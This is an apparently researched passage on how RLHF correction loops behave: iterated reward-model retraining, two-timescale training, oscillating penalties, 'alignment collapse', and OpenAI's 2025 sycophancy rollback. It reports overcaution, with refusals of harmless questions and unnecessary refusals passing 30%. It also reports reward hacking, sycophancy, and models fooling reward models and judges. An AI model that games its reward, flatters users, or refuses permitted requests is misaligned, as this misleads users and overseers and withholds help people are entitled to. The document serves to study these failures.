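Developers can also replace the whole reward model at intervals instead of patching one fault at a time, a method called iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback. They collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers, train a new reward model on them, and train the policy again. Bai, Jones and colleagues used this method in 2022 because they had trained their reward model on too few high-scoring answers for it to score such answers reliably.

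Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of reward-model retraining and tracked how much the reward model's scores differed from those of a stand-in for human judges. Their experiment is one of the few to follow a repeatedly corrected proxy under controlled conditions, though they were not testing the effect of delay.

### Design

The starting policy, called the base policy, was a language model with 410 million parameters that had already been trained on example answers. In each round, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a judge model with 7 billion parameters picked the better one. Wolf and colleagues then trained a reward model with 70 million parameters (160 million in some runs) and optimized the policy against it for 6,000 steps, evaluating every 300 steps. Most settings had eight random seeds, but one had only four because computing time ran short.

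The judge's score counts as the true reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) that experimenters usually make such a judge much larger than the reward model, because real human preferences are too complex for a limited network to capture. In this experiment, the judge was 100 times the size of the smaller reward model.

Wolf and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved from the base policy by KL divergence, in nats. In an answer of the maximum length, 256 tokens, a divergence of 200 nats means each token is typically a little over twice as likely under the trained policy as under the base policy. The KL penalty for moving that far was only 0.02 points of reward. When the reward model's scores for two answers differ by 0.02 points, the predicted chance that the judge prefers the higher-scoring one is 50.5%, so the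 penalty barely restrained the policy.

They varied three choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Comparisons for training the reward model | The newest 1,000; all so far; a sample of fixed size from all rounds |
| Reward that the policy maximizes | The newest reward model; the average or the lowest score of all reward models so far; one model with their averaged parameters |
| Start of the policy in each round | The base policy; the last round's final policy; a point in between |

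For the point in between, they mixed the parameters of two policies:

$$\pi_k^{\text{init}} = (1-\eta)\,\pi_{k-1}^{\text{init}} + \eta\,\pi_{k-1}$$

With $\eta = 0.5$, each round starts halfway between where the previous round began and ended. With $\eta = 0$, every round restarts from the base policy, and with $\eta = 1$, each round continues from where the previous one ended.

### Results

In the first round, the judge's score fell sharply below zero once the policy's divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the base policy kept positive scores even at high divergence, whichever comparisons the reward model had trained on. The gap between the reward model's scores and the judge's narrowed each round, but most methods improved little after the third round, and a small gap remained in every setting.

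Average scores don't show all of that gap, because optimization favours the highest-scoring answers, where errors matter most. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of the two models' scores. In every round, the distributions moved apart again once the policy had gone far enough from the base policy, and this happened fastest in the first round.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had predicted in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that iterated training would reduce the errors that occur when the policy produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, since new comparisons cover those answers. They expected it to leave the error caused by the ordinary noise in any imperfect score, which makes the top-scoring answers look better than they are. In the experiment, the collapse disappeared and a small gap remained, which fits this prediction,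 though Wolf and colleagues did not measure the two errors separately.

Keeping all the comparisons worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. With the smaller reward models, combining several did no better than using only the newest. With the larger ones, using the average or lowest score worked nearly as well by the fourth round as keeping all the comparisons.

The results also depended heavily on which policy each round started from. When each round continued from the last policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average score from the judge stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a point between the initial policy and the last one brought steady improvement on average, but the most overoptimized runs did not recover.

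### Old comparisons as memory

In control terms, the stored comparisons can be interpreted as the loop's memory, although Wolf and colleagues don't make this claim. A reward model trained on only the newest comparisons may lack information about why an earlier exploit was bad, so a policy restarted from the base policy could discover it again.

Memory can also steady the loop, as a simple illustration shows. Let $x_k$ be the reward model's error in round $k$ on a graded trait, such as how much it overvalues long answers. Suppose the policy exploits this error, and the resulting comparisons, used alone, would produce an error of $-c\,x_k$ in the next reward model. With all the comparisons kept, the new ones are only one part in $k+1$ of the data. If the errors simply average, then

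$$x_{k+1} = -c\,x_k \ \text{ (newest only)}, \qquad x_{k+1} = \frac{k-c}{k+1}\,x_k \ \text{ (all kept)}$$

For $c = 1.5$ and an initial error of 10, this gives:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest comparisons only | 10 | −15 | 22.5 | −33.8 |
| All comparisons kept | 10 | −2.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

When the reward model is retrained on only the newest comparisons, the swings grow whenever $c$ is above 1. When it is retrained on all the comparisons so far, the error eventually shrinks for any positive $c$, because each round has less influence than the one before. However, the model also responds more slowly. By the tenth round, new comparisons make up only 10% of the data, so the model would take a long time to adjust if the judges changed their minds.

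Related theory covers models that influence the data they next train on. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) proved that repeated retraining converges if the data do not respond too strongly to the model. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) gives the condition as $\epsilon < \gamma/\beta$, where $\epsilon$ measures the strength of that response and the constants $\gamma$ and $\beta$ describe the training loss. The ratio $\epsilon\beta/\gamma$ corresponds to $c$ and must be below 1. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that also training on data from earlier rounds can speed up convergence.

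Wolf and colleagues point out that their procedure generally does not meet the condition that would guarantee convergence, because a small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the policy.

The experiment only modestly supports the memory interpretation. By the fourth round, a reward model that kept all its comparisons had trained on 4,000, against 1,000 for one that used only the newest. The fixed-size sample covered all the rounds without adding to the total, which helps separate the effect of memory from the effect of more data. It did only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone, and the newest-only setting was the one with four seeds. Most of the benefit of keeping everything probably came from having more data.

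Old comparisons can also be useful without new ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that retrains the reward model in stages, giving more weight to the comparisons most relevant to the current policy. Without additional labels, the method reached a higher final reward than standard training.

Old comparisons help, even though pooling old audits made the water tank less stable. A comparison records which of two answers the judge prefers, and it stays correct when the policy changes, as long as the judge's standards stay the same. An old exploit rate, however, describes a policy that has since changed.

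### Restarting the policy

A policy that continues from round to round accumulates the effects of every reward model it has trained on, much as the tank's level reflects all the past errors in its inflow. Restarting from the base policy clears the accumulated error, which the bather in the shower cannot do.

A restart also discards progress. After four rounds, Wolf and colleagues had run 24,000 steps of policy training, but the final policy had received only 6,000. Starting a round between the base policy and the previous round's final policy keeps a share $\eta$ of each round's changes, good and bad. In the runs that did this, the KL penalty pulled the policy towards the start of the current round instead of the base policy. If that starting point already contained an exploit, the penalty would have slightly discouraged removing it.

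Wolf and colleagues blame a loss of variety for the continued policies' failure to recover, which late correction alone does not explain. A policy that has trained for too long tends to give much the same answer every time. Reinforcement learning relies on differences in reward between answers, so even an accurate new reward model then has little effect. Comparisons between the policy's answers are presumably less informative too, because the judge has to choose between near-copies. Correcting earlier might have preserved the variety, which a stronger correction would not restore. Wolf and colleagues recommend stopping each round early if the next will build on its policy.

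### What the experiment could not show

Four rounds are too few to rule out oscillation. In the round-by-round model of late audits, a loop at its stability limit completes a cycle every two rounds with no delay and every six rounds with a one-round delay. The experiment would have covered two full cycles in the first case but less than one in the second. Averaging over seeds could also have cancelled out-of-step swings. The published measures were reward scores and divergences, which would not show whether answers had gone from too long to too short.

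The experiment also did not vary the delay. The judge answered immediately, and each round's comparisons came from the policy that had just finished training. An exploit that emerged 1,000 steps into a round went uncorrected for the remaining 5,000, but the interval between corrections was the same in every setting. An experimenter could test the delayed-controller model by training each reward model on answers from two rounds earlier, or by changing the number of steps per round. If the delayed-controller model is right, older comparisons should produce larger swings, and a gentler update should reduce them.

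Unlike people, the judge never changed its standards. It also gave the loop an outside reference. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a reward model and a policy that adapt to each other without such a reference can settle on shared shortcuts.

### Larger models and longer runs

Later studies used much larger models, though none of those described here is a replication. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter policy to reply in counselling conversations. Their reward model rewarded habits such as opening with "Okay", which spread to about 60% of replies. They added about 15,000 comparisons targeting the known habits to the original set of about 30,000, then retrained the reward model.

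The new reward model failed in the same way. Its score kept rising during training while an outside measure of quality rose and then fell, and most of the exploits were new. This was a single retraining on one task, and the added comparisons did not come from new human judgements. The preferred answer in each pair had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so errors nobody had identified could have carried over.

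More rounds may also reveal problems that four would miss. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) studied repeated loophole patching. In a run of 100 rounds, most environments reached their highest scores early, but the total number of loopholes kept growing to the end.

The largest case comes from Meta. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model for chatting in character. They trained each version from the same Llama 3.1 checkpoint and trained the reward models on all the comparisons collected so far, the two choices that worked best for Wolf and colleagues. The reward models still went out of date quickly. These are their accuracies on comparisons from live conversations, where guessing would score 50%:

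| Latest data in training | Accuracy on that batch | Accuracy on the next batch |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 60.8% | 50.3% |
| 18 October 2024 | 64.4% | 51.0% |
| 18 November 2024 | 62.8% | 54.6% |

Adding new batches of training data did not make the reward models worse on old batches, so the models could keep up with changes. In a test on users, a policy trained on prompts from conversations with the latest version had 10.6% more engagement per active user than one trained on older prompts.

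Version 12 was optimized too far against the reward model. The reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations but only 43.7% of the time on internal test conversations, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues then decided to keep the rate on users' conversations below 65%, and engagement improved again over the next three versions. Limiting how much each version can raise the reward model's score resembles lowering the correction gain.

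Other measures also peaked and then subsided. Unnecessary refusals in internal tests passed 30% around versions 5 and 6 and ended near 20%. Nie and colleagues conclude that the process corrects itself. The recorded swings did not keep growing, but the team changed its data, methods and guidelines between versions, so nobody can tell how much of the recovery came from gentler or quicker correction. Engagement is also only a proxy for what is good for users, and a model can raise it in ways that serve them badly.

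## Reward model and policy trained together on two timescales

Wolf and colleagues trained the reward model and the policy in turns, keeping each fixed while the other learned. Developers can also train both at once, as Christiano and colleagues did. The outcome then depends partly on their relative learning speeds.

### A fast learner and a slow one

Let $x_n$ be the parameters of the faster learner after $n$ updates and $y_n$ those of the slower one. Each moves in a direction that depends on both, plus some noise:

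$$x_{n+1} = x_n + a_n\big[h(x_n, y_n) + \text{noise}\big], \qquad y_{n+1} = y_n + b_n\big[g(x_n, y_n) + \text{noise}\big]$$

The step sizes $a_n$ and $b_n$ have to satisfy three conditions, which Borkar (2024) sets out in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*:

$$\sum a_n = \sum b_n = \infty, \qquad \sum \big(a_n^2 + b_n^2\big) < \infty, \qquad \frac{b_n}{a_n} \to 0$$

Each learner's step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that neither learner gets stuck early, but they must shrink fast enough for the noise to average out. To separate the timescales, the slower learner's steps must also shrink faster than the other's. *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2020) uses step sizes that shrink as $n^{-2/3}$ for the faster learner and $n^{-1}$ for the slower one. If both start with the same step size, the slower learner's steps are a tenth of the faster one's after 1,000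 updates and a hundredth after a million.

While the fast learner is moving, $y$ hardly changes, so $x$ has time to settle at a value $\lambda(y)$ determined by the current $y$. The slow learner's updates therefore always use an $x$ that has already settled, and $y$ closely follows the path given by $y' = g(\lambda(y), y)$. If that path leads to a single resting point $y^*$, the pair $(x, y)$ converges to $(\lambda(y^*), y^*)$ with probability 1.

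The theorem assumes that $h$ and $g$ change smoothly enough, that the noise averages to zero and isn't too large, and that the parameters stay bounded. Borkar notes that boundedness usually needs a separate proof. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes such a proof. The theorem also requires that $x$ have a unique stable resting point for every fixed $y$, and that $y$ have one once $x$ has settled.

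Neural networks rarely have a single resting point. Borkar extends the analysis to learners without one, but the conclusion is weaker because the slow learner may then approach a set of states that includes cycles. Real training also tends to keep the two learning rates in a fixed ratio. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) shows that when one learner minimizes what the other maximizes, a large enough fixed ratio is sufficient for convergence near suitable solutions.

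Either the policy or the reward model can be the fast learner. The policy learned faster in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. If developers instead retrain the reward model almost to convergence after every small policy update, the reward model learns faster.

### Going round in circles

Suppose one player chooses $x$ to make the product $xy$ small, while the other chooses $y$ to make it large. Each follows its own gradient:

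$$x' = -y, \qquad y' = x$$

The solution is $x = y = 0$, where neither player can do better by moving alone. But the rate of change of $x^2 + y^2$ is $-2xy + 2xy = 0$, so the players stay at a constant distance from the solution and circle it forever. When $x$ reaches zero, $y$ is at its largest in magnitude, so $x$ keeps moving past zero.

In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) found this motion in a very small generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces data and a discriminator learns to tell that data from real data. In their example, all the real data sit at zero, the generator puts all its data at one point, and the discriminator is a straight line through zero. With the simplest loss, this is the game $xy$. The discriminator's slope is steepest when the generator reaches the real data.

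With finite steps, the outcome depends on whether the players move simultaneously or in turn. If they move simultaneously with a step size of 0.1, their distance from the solution grows by 0.5% per step, or about 37% per revolution. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) calls this failure to converge well known. When the players took turns, Mescheder and colleagues saw stable cycles that neither grew nor shrank. The only difference is that a player who moves simultaneously responds to an opponent's position that is one step old, and this delay turns the cycle into an outward spiral.

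Making one player faster turns the circle into an ellipse but doesn't stop the motion. As long as $y$ is not zero, $x$ keeps moving in the same direction instead of settling, so the convergence theorem does not apply. Mescheder and colleagues confirmed that two-timescale updates did not help in their example. Training did converge when they added a penalty on the discriminator's slope, which pulls the slope back towards zero.

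### A trait and an accumulating penalty

The same two ingredients, an accumulating response and a pull towards rest, decide how much delay a learned penalty can tolerate. In this illustration, $x$ is the excess of an unwanted trait, such as flattery, and $w$ is a penalty on it, measured from the level at which the trait would stay on target. Time is in days:

$$x'(t) = -\beta\,x(t) - \eta\,w(t), \qquad w'(t) = \kappa\,x(t-T)$$

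The penalty grows at a rate set by $\kappa$ while audits from $T$ days ago show too much of the trait. The policy responds to the penalty at a rate set by $\eta$. The term $-\beta x$ pulls $x$ back towards zero without delay.

A KL penalty provides this kind of pull. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse a policy whose actions are numbers clustered tightly around an average. If the reference policy is centred on zero, the KL divergence is half the square of that average plus a constant, so the penalty pulls the average back towards zero in proportion to its distance from it. The same holds approximately for small departures from any reference model. If developers replace the reference with the latest policy every round, the penalty no longer pulls the policy back to its original behaviour and does less to stabilise the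 loop.

To find the delay margin, follow a cycle of frequency $\omega$ round the loop. The accumulating penalty multiplies its size by $\kappa/\omega$ and adds a quarter of a cycle of lag. The policy multiplies it by $\eta/\sqrt{\omega^2+\beta^2}$ and adds a lag of $\arctan(\omega/\beta)$. The signal comes back at its original size when

$$\omega\sqrt{\omega^2+\beta^2} = \eta\kappa, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \omega^2 = \frac{\sqrt{\beta^4 + 4(\eta\kappa)^2} - \beta^2}{2}$$

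The phase margin at this frequency is $\pi/2 - \arctan(\omega/\beta)$, which equals $\arctan(\beta/\omega)$, and therefore

$$\text{delay margin} = \frac{\arctan(\beta/\omega)}{\omega}$$

| Pull $\beta$ per day | Delay margin at $\eta\kappa = 0.05$ | Delay margin at $\eta\kappa = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 days | 1.0 days |
| 0.2 | 4.5 days | 2.1 days |
| 0.4 | 10.7 days | 4.9 days |

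Without the pull, the loop is the game $xy$ again. The penalty and the policy each add a quarter of a cycle of lag, which leaves no phase margin, so any delay makes the swings grow. The water tank accumulates only once, so it could always tolerate some delay.

Even a stable loop overshoots here. With $\beta = 0.2$, $\eta\kappa = 0.05$ and no delay, a trait that starts 10 points too high reaches its target after 5.5 days. The penalty is highest at that point, and it pushes the trait to 3.3 points below the target by day 11.

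Separating the timescales makes this overshoot smaller and stops the repeated swings, provided there is some pull. If the penalty changes slowly, the trait keeps up with it at $x = -\eta w/\beta$, and the loop behaves like the tank with a gain of $\eta\kappa/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.2$ and no delay, the oscillation disappears once $\eta\kappa$ is 0.01 or less. At 0.01, the same trait still falls 1.4 points below its target once, because the penalty can only come back down while the trait is too low. The tank formula gives a delay limit of 31 days at that setting, and the exact calculation gives 27. However, a slow penalty leaves the fault in place for longer.

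### Refitting the penalty each time

Developers could instead work out the whole penalty afresh from the latest audit and discard the old one, so that $w(t) = c\,x(t-T)$. The loop becomes

$$x'(t) = -\beta\,x(t) - \eta c\,x(t-T)$$

This is the earlier equation for an error that shrinks by itself, so the loop is stable at every delay if $\eta c$ is no larger than $\beta$. If $\eta c$ is larger than $\beta$, the formula for the longest tolerable delay of a growing error still applies, with $a = -\beta$ and $K = \eta c$, as *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay* confirms.

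The refitted penalty has a drawback, because it exists only while the trait does. Suppose that training keeps pushing the trait up by 2 points a day and that $\beta$ is 0.2. These are the levels at which the trait settles:

| Penalty | Trait settles at | Longest stable delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – |
| Refitted, $\eta c = 0.15$ | 5.7 | Any |
| Refitted, $\eta c = 0.3$ | 4.0 | 10.3 days |
| Refitted, $\eta c = 0.6$ | 2.5 | 3.4 days |
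| Accumulating, $\eta\kappa = 0.05$ | 0 | 4.5 days |

A refitted penalty is safe at every delay only if $\eta c \le \beta$, which means it can remove at most half of the trait. Only the accumulating penalty removes the whole trait, because it keeps growing until none of the trait is left. Retraining a reward model from scratch is closer to refitting, while adding successive penalties to the same reward is closer to accumulation.

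### Oscillating penalties in safe reinforcement learning

Accumulating penalties have caused oscillations in real training runs. In safe reinforcement learning, a policy earns reward while keeping some measured quantity within a limit, such as the number of times a robot touches a hazard. A common method multiplies this quantity by a learned penalty and raises the penalty whenever the quantity is above the limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this method can oscillate.

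Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, tested it on simulated robots that had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding obstacles. In most environments, the cost oscillated or overshot and settled slowly. In one example with a four-legged robot, the penalty lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle throughout training, as expected of an accumulating response. They also point out that the existing convergence proofs relied on updating the penalty more slowly than the policy, which lets the policy break the limit many times before the penalty takes full effect.

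They added a second part to the penalty, proportional to the latest excess cost, which damped most of the oscillation and kept the reward high. In the flattery illustration, the same fix would combine the accumulating penalty with a refitted one. With $\eta\kappa = 0.05$ and a refitted part of $\eta c = 0.1$, the delay margin rises from 4.5 to 6.1 days at $\beta = 0.2$, and from zero to 1.9 days at $\beta = 0$. The accumulating part still removes the trait completely.

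When Stooke and colleagues made the penalty accumulate faster, the cycles became shorter and smaller and finally disappeared. The penalty also jumped between its extremes, and the policy earned less reward. The shrinking cycles are consistent with the delayed-controller model. They measured the cost afresh at every iteration, so the loop had very little delay, and without delay a faster penalty produces quicker and smaller swings because it responds to each rise in cost earlier. With measurements several days old, the same change would use up the delay margin.

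### A policy that shapes its own reward model

The penalty discussed so far tracks a trait that audits measure correctly. When developers retrain a whole reward model, its training data come from the policy, so the policy's behaviour affects how the next reward model scores it. Gauthier and colleagues argue that ordinary training ignores this effect and can therefore lead to what they call alignment collapse. In such a collapse, the policy shifts towards answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers reinforces the errors instead of removing them.

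A one-dimensional example, adapted from their analysis of a linear reward model, shows how this can happen. Suppose answers have a length $\ell$, and people like a length of 2 best:

$$U(\ell) = 10\,e^{-0.3(\ell-2)^2}$$

The reward model's score is proportional to answer length, $r = m\ell$, so it cannot represent a preferred length. Each retraining sets $m = U(\ell)/\ell$, so that the model scores the policy's current answers correctly. The policy maximizes $m\ell - 0.1\ell^2$, where the last term stands in for the KL penalty.

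The policy starts at a length of 1 and lengthens its answers because the line slopes upwards. It continues past the best length, where utility is 10, because the retrained line still slopes upwards there. It stops at a length of 3.96, where the slope of the line balances the penalty and utility is only 3.1.

At this point the reward model correctly scores the policy's answers at 3.1, so an audit that compared scores with true quality on current answers would find no error. But the reward model would give the wrong scores to shorter answers, which the policy no longer produces.

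Gauthier and colleagues prove a result of this kind for many dimensions. In their version, the policy responds fully to each reward model, while the reward model learns in small steps. Under their conditions on the starting point and the learning rate, the policy moves only along the direction that the first reward model favoured. It approaches its final position steadily and ends up beyond the best point in that direction.

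### The missing term in the gradient

Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters, $\phi$ the reward model's, and $J(\theta, \phi)$ the policy's objective. If retraining always brings the reward model to its best fit $\phi^*(\theta)$, then the full effect of changing the policy is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}J\big(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big) = \frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

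Ordinary training uses only the first term, as if the reward model would never change. The second term, which Gauthier and colleagues call parameter steering, is the effect of the policy's answers on its future scores. In the length example, the first term is zero at a length of 3.96, so training stops there. The omitted second term is about −4.5 at that length, which would push strongly towards shorter answers. A policy that used both terms would in effect maximize $U(\ell) - 0.1\ell^2$ and settle at a length of 1.94, with a utility of 9.99.

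The full term is too expensive to compute for a large model, so their method, foresighted policy optimization, considers only how training on an answer would change the score of that same answer. If the reward model minimizes squared error, the correction to an answer's reward is

$$-\gamma\,(r - U)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r\rVert^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets its strength and the squared gradient measures how easily retraining would move the score. For instance, suppose one answer scores 8 but is worth 5, and another scores 7 and is worth 7. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and a squared gradient of 4, the first answer's reward drops to 6.8, and the policy prefers the second.

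This version needs the true utility $U$, which developers do not have during training. A second version, lookahead, estimates the error from how an answer's score changed between the last two versions of the reward model. If the score has been falling, the policy treats the answer as overrated. Like the Smith predictor, lookahead responds to a correction before it has fully arrived.

Foresight helps only if the labels are accurate. The full steering term rewards any answer that raises the policy's later scores, including answers that mislead the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues describe sycophancy as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer a reward model into overrating it. If human judges are easy to fool, the steering term would reward a foresighted policy for fooling them.

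### Toy settings and Llama-3.2-1B

In the first toy experiment, the policy chose 50 numbers, and people cared about only three of them. Under ordinary training with a linear reward model, the policy put more and more into the other 47, and true utility fell while the proxy reward stayed high. With the correction, the policy ended close to the ideal.

The second experiment used a small neural network as the reward model and ran for 4,000 iterations. The ordinary policy first gained utility and then drifted away from the best point, while the corrected policy approached it. Results were similar across five random seeds. In both toy experiments, the correction had access to the true utility.

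Gauthier and colleagues also found two ways to improve ordinary training without foresight. A larger reward model, with 256 units per layer instead of 32, largely eliminated the collapse. Increasing the store of recent samples from 1 to 500 did not reliably help, but keeping all the past data let the ordinary policy approach the best point. Wolf and colleagues similarly found that the gap narrowed when they kept every comparison.

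For the language-model test, they trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 iterations. In each one, the policy wrote eight short answers to a prompt and trained on the one with the best score. A frozen copy of the model stood in for human judges. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions designed to test truthfulness:

| Comparison | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Ties | Win rate without ties |
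|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with judge's utility, against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead, against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Correction with judge's utility, against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63.2% figure probably overstates the value of foresight. That version consulted the frozen judge about all eight answers before choosing one, while ordinary training used the judge only to label data for the reward model. Lookahead is the fairer comparison, but its advantage is small, and nearly half of the questions were tied. All the language-model training used a single random seed, so another run could give a different margin.

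General knowledge scores stayed at about 49% for all three policies. But in some published examples, the policy with the stronger correction declined to answer harmless questions, such as how much of the brain people use.

The theory also assumes that the reward model has a unique best fit. Gauthier and colleagues used a condition that guarantees this, but in the neural-network experiment the condition failed at all 81 points they checked. At most of those points, the simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as a fuller calculation.

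### Settling in the wrong place

Alignment collapse and delay-induced oscillation are both failures of repeated correction, but they leave different records. An oscillating trait keeps crossing its target, and a shorter delay or a gentler correction shrinks the swings. In the length example, the answers pass the best length once and never return. True utility falls to a low level and stays there. (The policy's parameters can still move about. In the neural-network experiment, the plotted path appeared to oscillate, although true utility did not.)

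The equation for the final length, $U(\ell) = 0.2\,\ell^2$, includes neither the delay nor the speed of either learner. Retraining the reward model every hour instead of every week would therefore bring the policy to the same length, 3.96, though perhaps sooner. The two-timescale theorem gives conditions under which the learners settle, but it doesn't guarantee that they settle somewhere good.

Faster retraining may still help while the policy is changing. Gauthier and colleagues describe a policy that has already moved on to other overrated answers by the time the reward model corrects the first ones, and quicker correction would leave it less time to do so. Once the loop has settled, though, developers need information that the policy's own answers do not provide. In the length example, they could ask people to compare the current answers with shorter ones and use a reward model that can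 represent a preferred length.

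## Sycophancy in ChatGPT and its correction in 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its chatbot, ChatGPT, so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. In August users complained that the next model was cold, and OpenAI made it warmer. This looks like the oscillation of a feedback loop that corrects late. Unlike the experiments, the episode gives real dates for when a product in everyday use was corrected.

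### The April update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

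The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells an example in which a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT provided them.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well.

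That response was a poor check on the new reward because the user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An answer that got an undeserved thumbs-up in training could get one in the trial too. Like an audit, the testers' doubts came from a source other than those ratings, but OpenAI gave the doubts less weight than the numbers.

### Five days to withdraw, fifteen weeks to retrain

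OpenAI dates the update to 25 April, although the rollout began the day before:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 April | OpenAI begins the rollout |
| 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| 27 April | OpenAI decides that the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the system prompt late that night |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| 29 April | OpenAI announces the rollback |
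| 2 May | OpenAI publishes its fuller explanation |
| 7 August | OpenAI releases GPT-5, which it has trained to be less sycophantic |

(A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation.)

Detection took about three days from the start of the rollout, and repair took about two more. Diagnosis came last, and on 2 May OpenAI offered only an "early assessment" of the cause. A rollback can be this fast because, if an acceptable earlier version exists, nobody has to know what went wrong. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record another quick rollback in June 2025, when the company withdrew an o4-mini update after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content.

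These times are measured from the launch, but the fault was older. Testers had doubts before the launch, though OpenAI does not give the date. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* also notes that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions for a while, and that the April update made this much worse.

The rollback did not eliminate sycophancy either. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of test conversations of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons at length. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers from the main model were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

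That repair reached users 15 weeks after the April update. The prompt change had taken hours, but OpenAI notes that prompts have less effect on a model's answers than changes to its training.

### From flattering to cold

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes the model as "less effusively agreeable" and acknowledges that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction. OpenAI removed the older models from ChatGPT at the same time. Tangermann, in *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*, reports that users accustomed to GPT-4o found GPT-5 cold and its answers short. Just over 24 hours after announcing GPT-4o's removal, OpenAI said it would bring the model back.

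On 15 August, eight days after releasing GPT-5, OpenAI announced that it was making the model "warmer and friendlier" because users had found it too formal. According to BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, the change added small touches such as "Good question", and OpenAI said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The correction took up to a day to reach everyone.

Some users then objected to the warmth. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reported a new backlash. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that "Great question!" was appearing in answers where it had not before.

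OpenAI moved in the same direction again on 12 November, when its *GPT‑5.1* (2025) introduced a default model that was "now warmer". Users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar.

### Late correction or a side effect

The three complaints followed releases on 25 April, 7 August and 12 November, which are 104 and 97 days apart. This spacing probably reflects OpenAI's release schedule, because users can complain about a new tone only when a new version comes out. If it instead came from a feedback loop at its stability limit, the full cycle of 201 days would imply a delay of about 50 days, a quarter of the cycle.

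The published scores suggest that OpenAI still had an error to correct when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. The GPT-4o version then in use was nearly three times as sycophantic as GPT-5, whose sycophancy score was low but above zero. The complaints were about warmth, which also varies by degree, and OpenAI published no measurements of it.

Cutting sycophancy can make a model colder without any delay. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had a simulated user put pressure on eight current models over ten-turn conversations. They scored sycophancy in 390 scenarios and a second kind of failure in another 110. A model failed the second test if it ignored or distorted what the user had shared, or overrode the user's choices, which is roughly what people mean by cold. They then changed the system prompt. These are the failure rates for two of the models:

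| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold | GPT-6 Astra, sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra, cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Hold firm, but with warmth | 24.9% | At most 1.8% | 8.2% | At most 0.9% |

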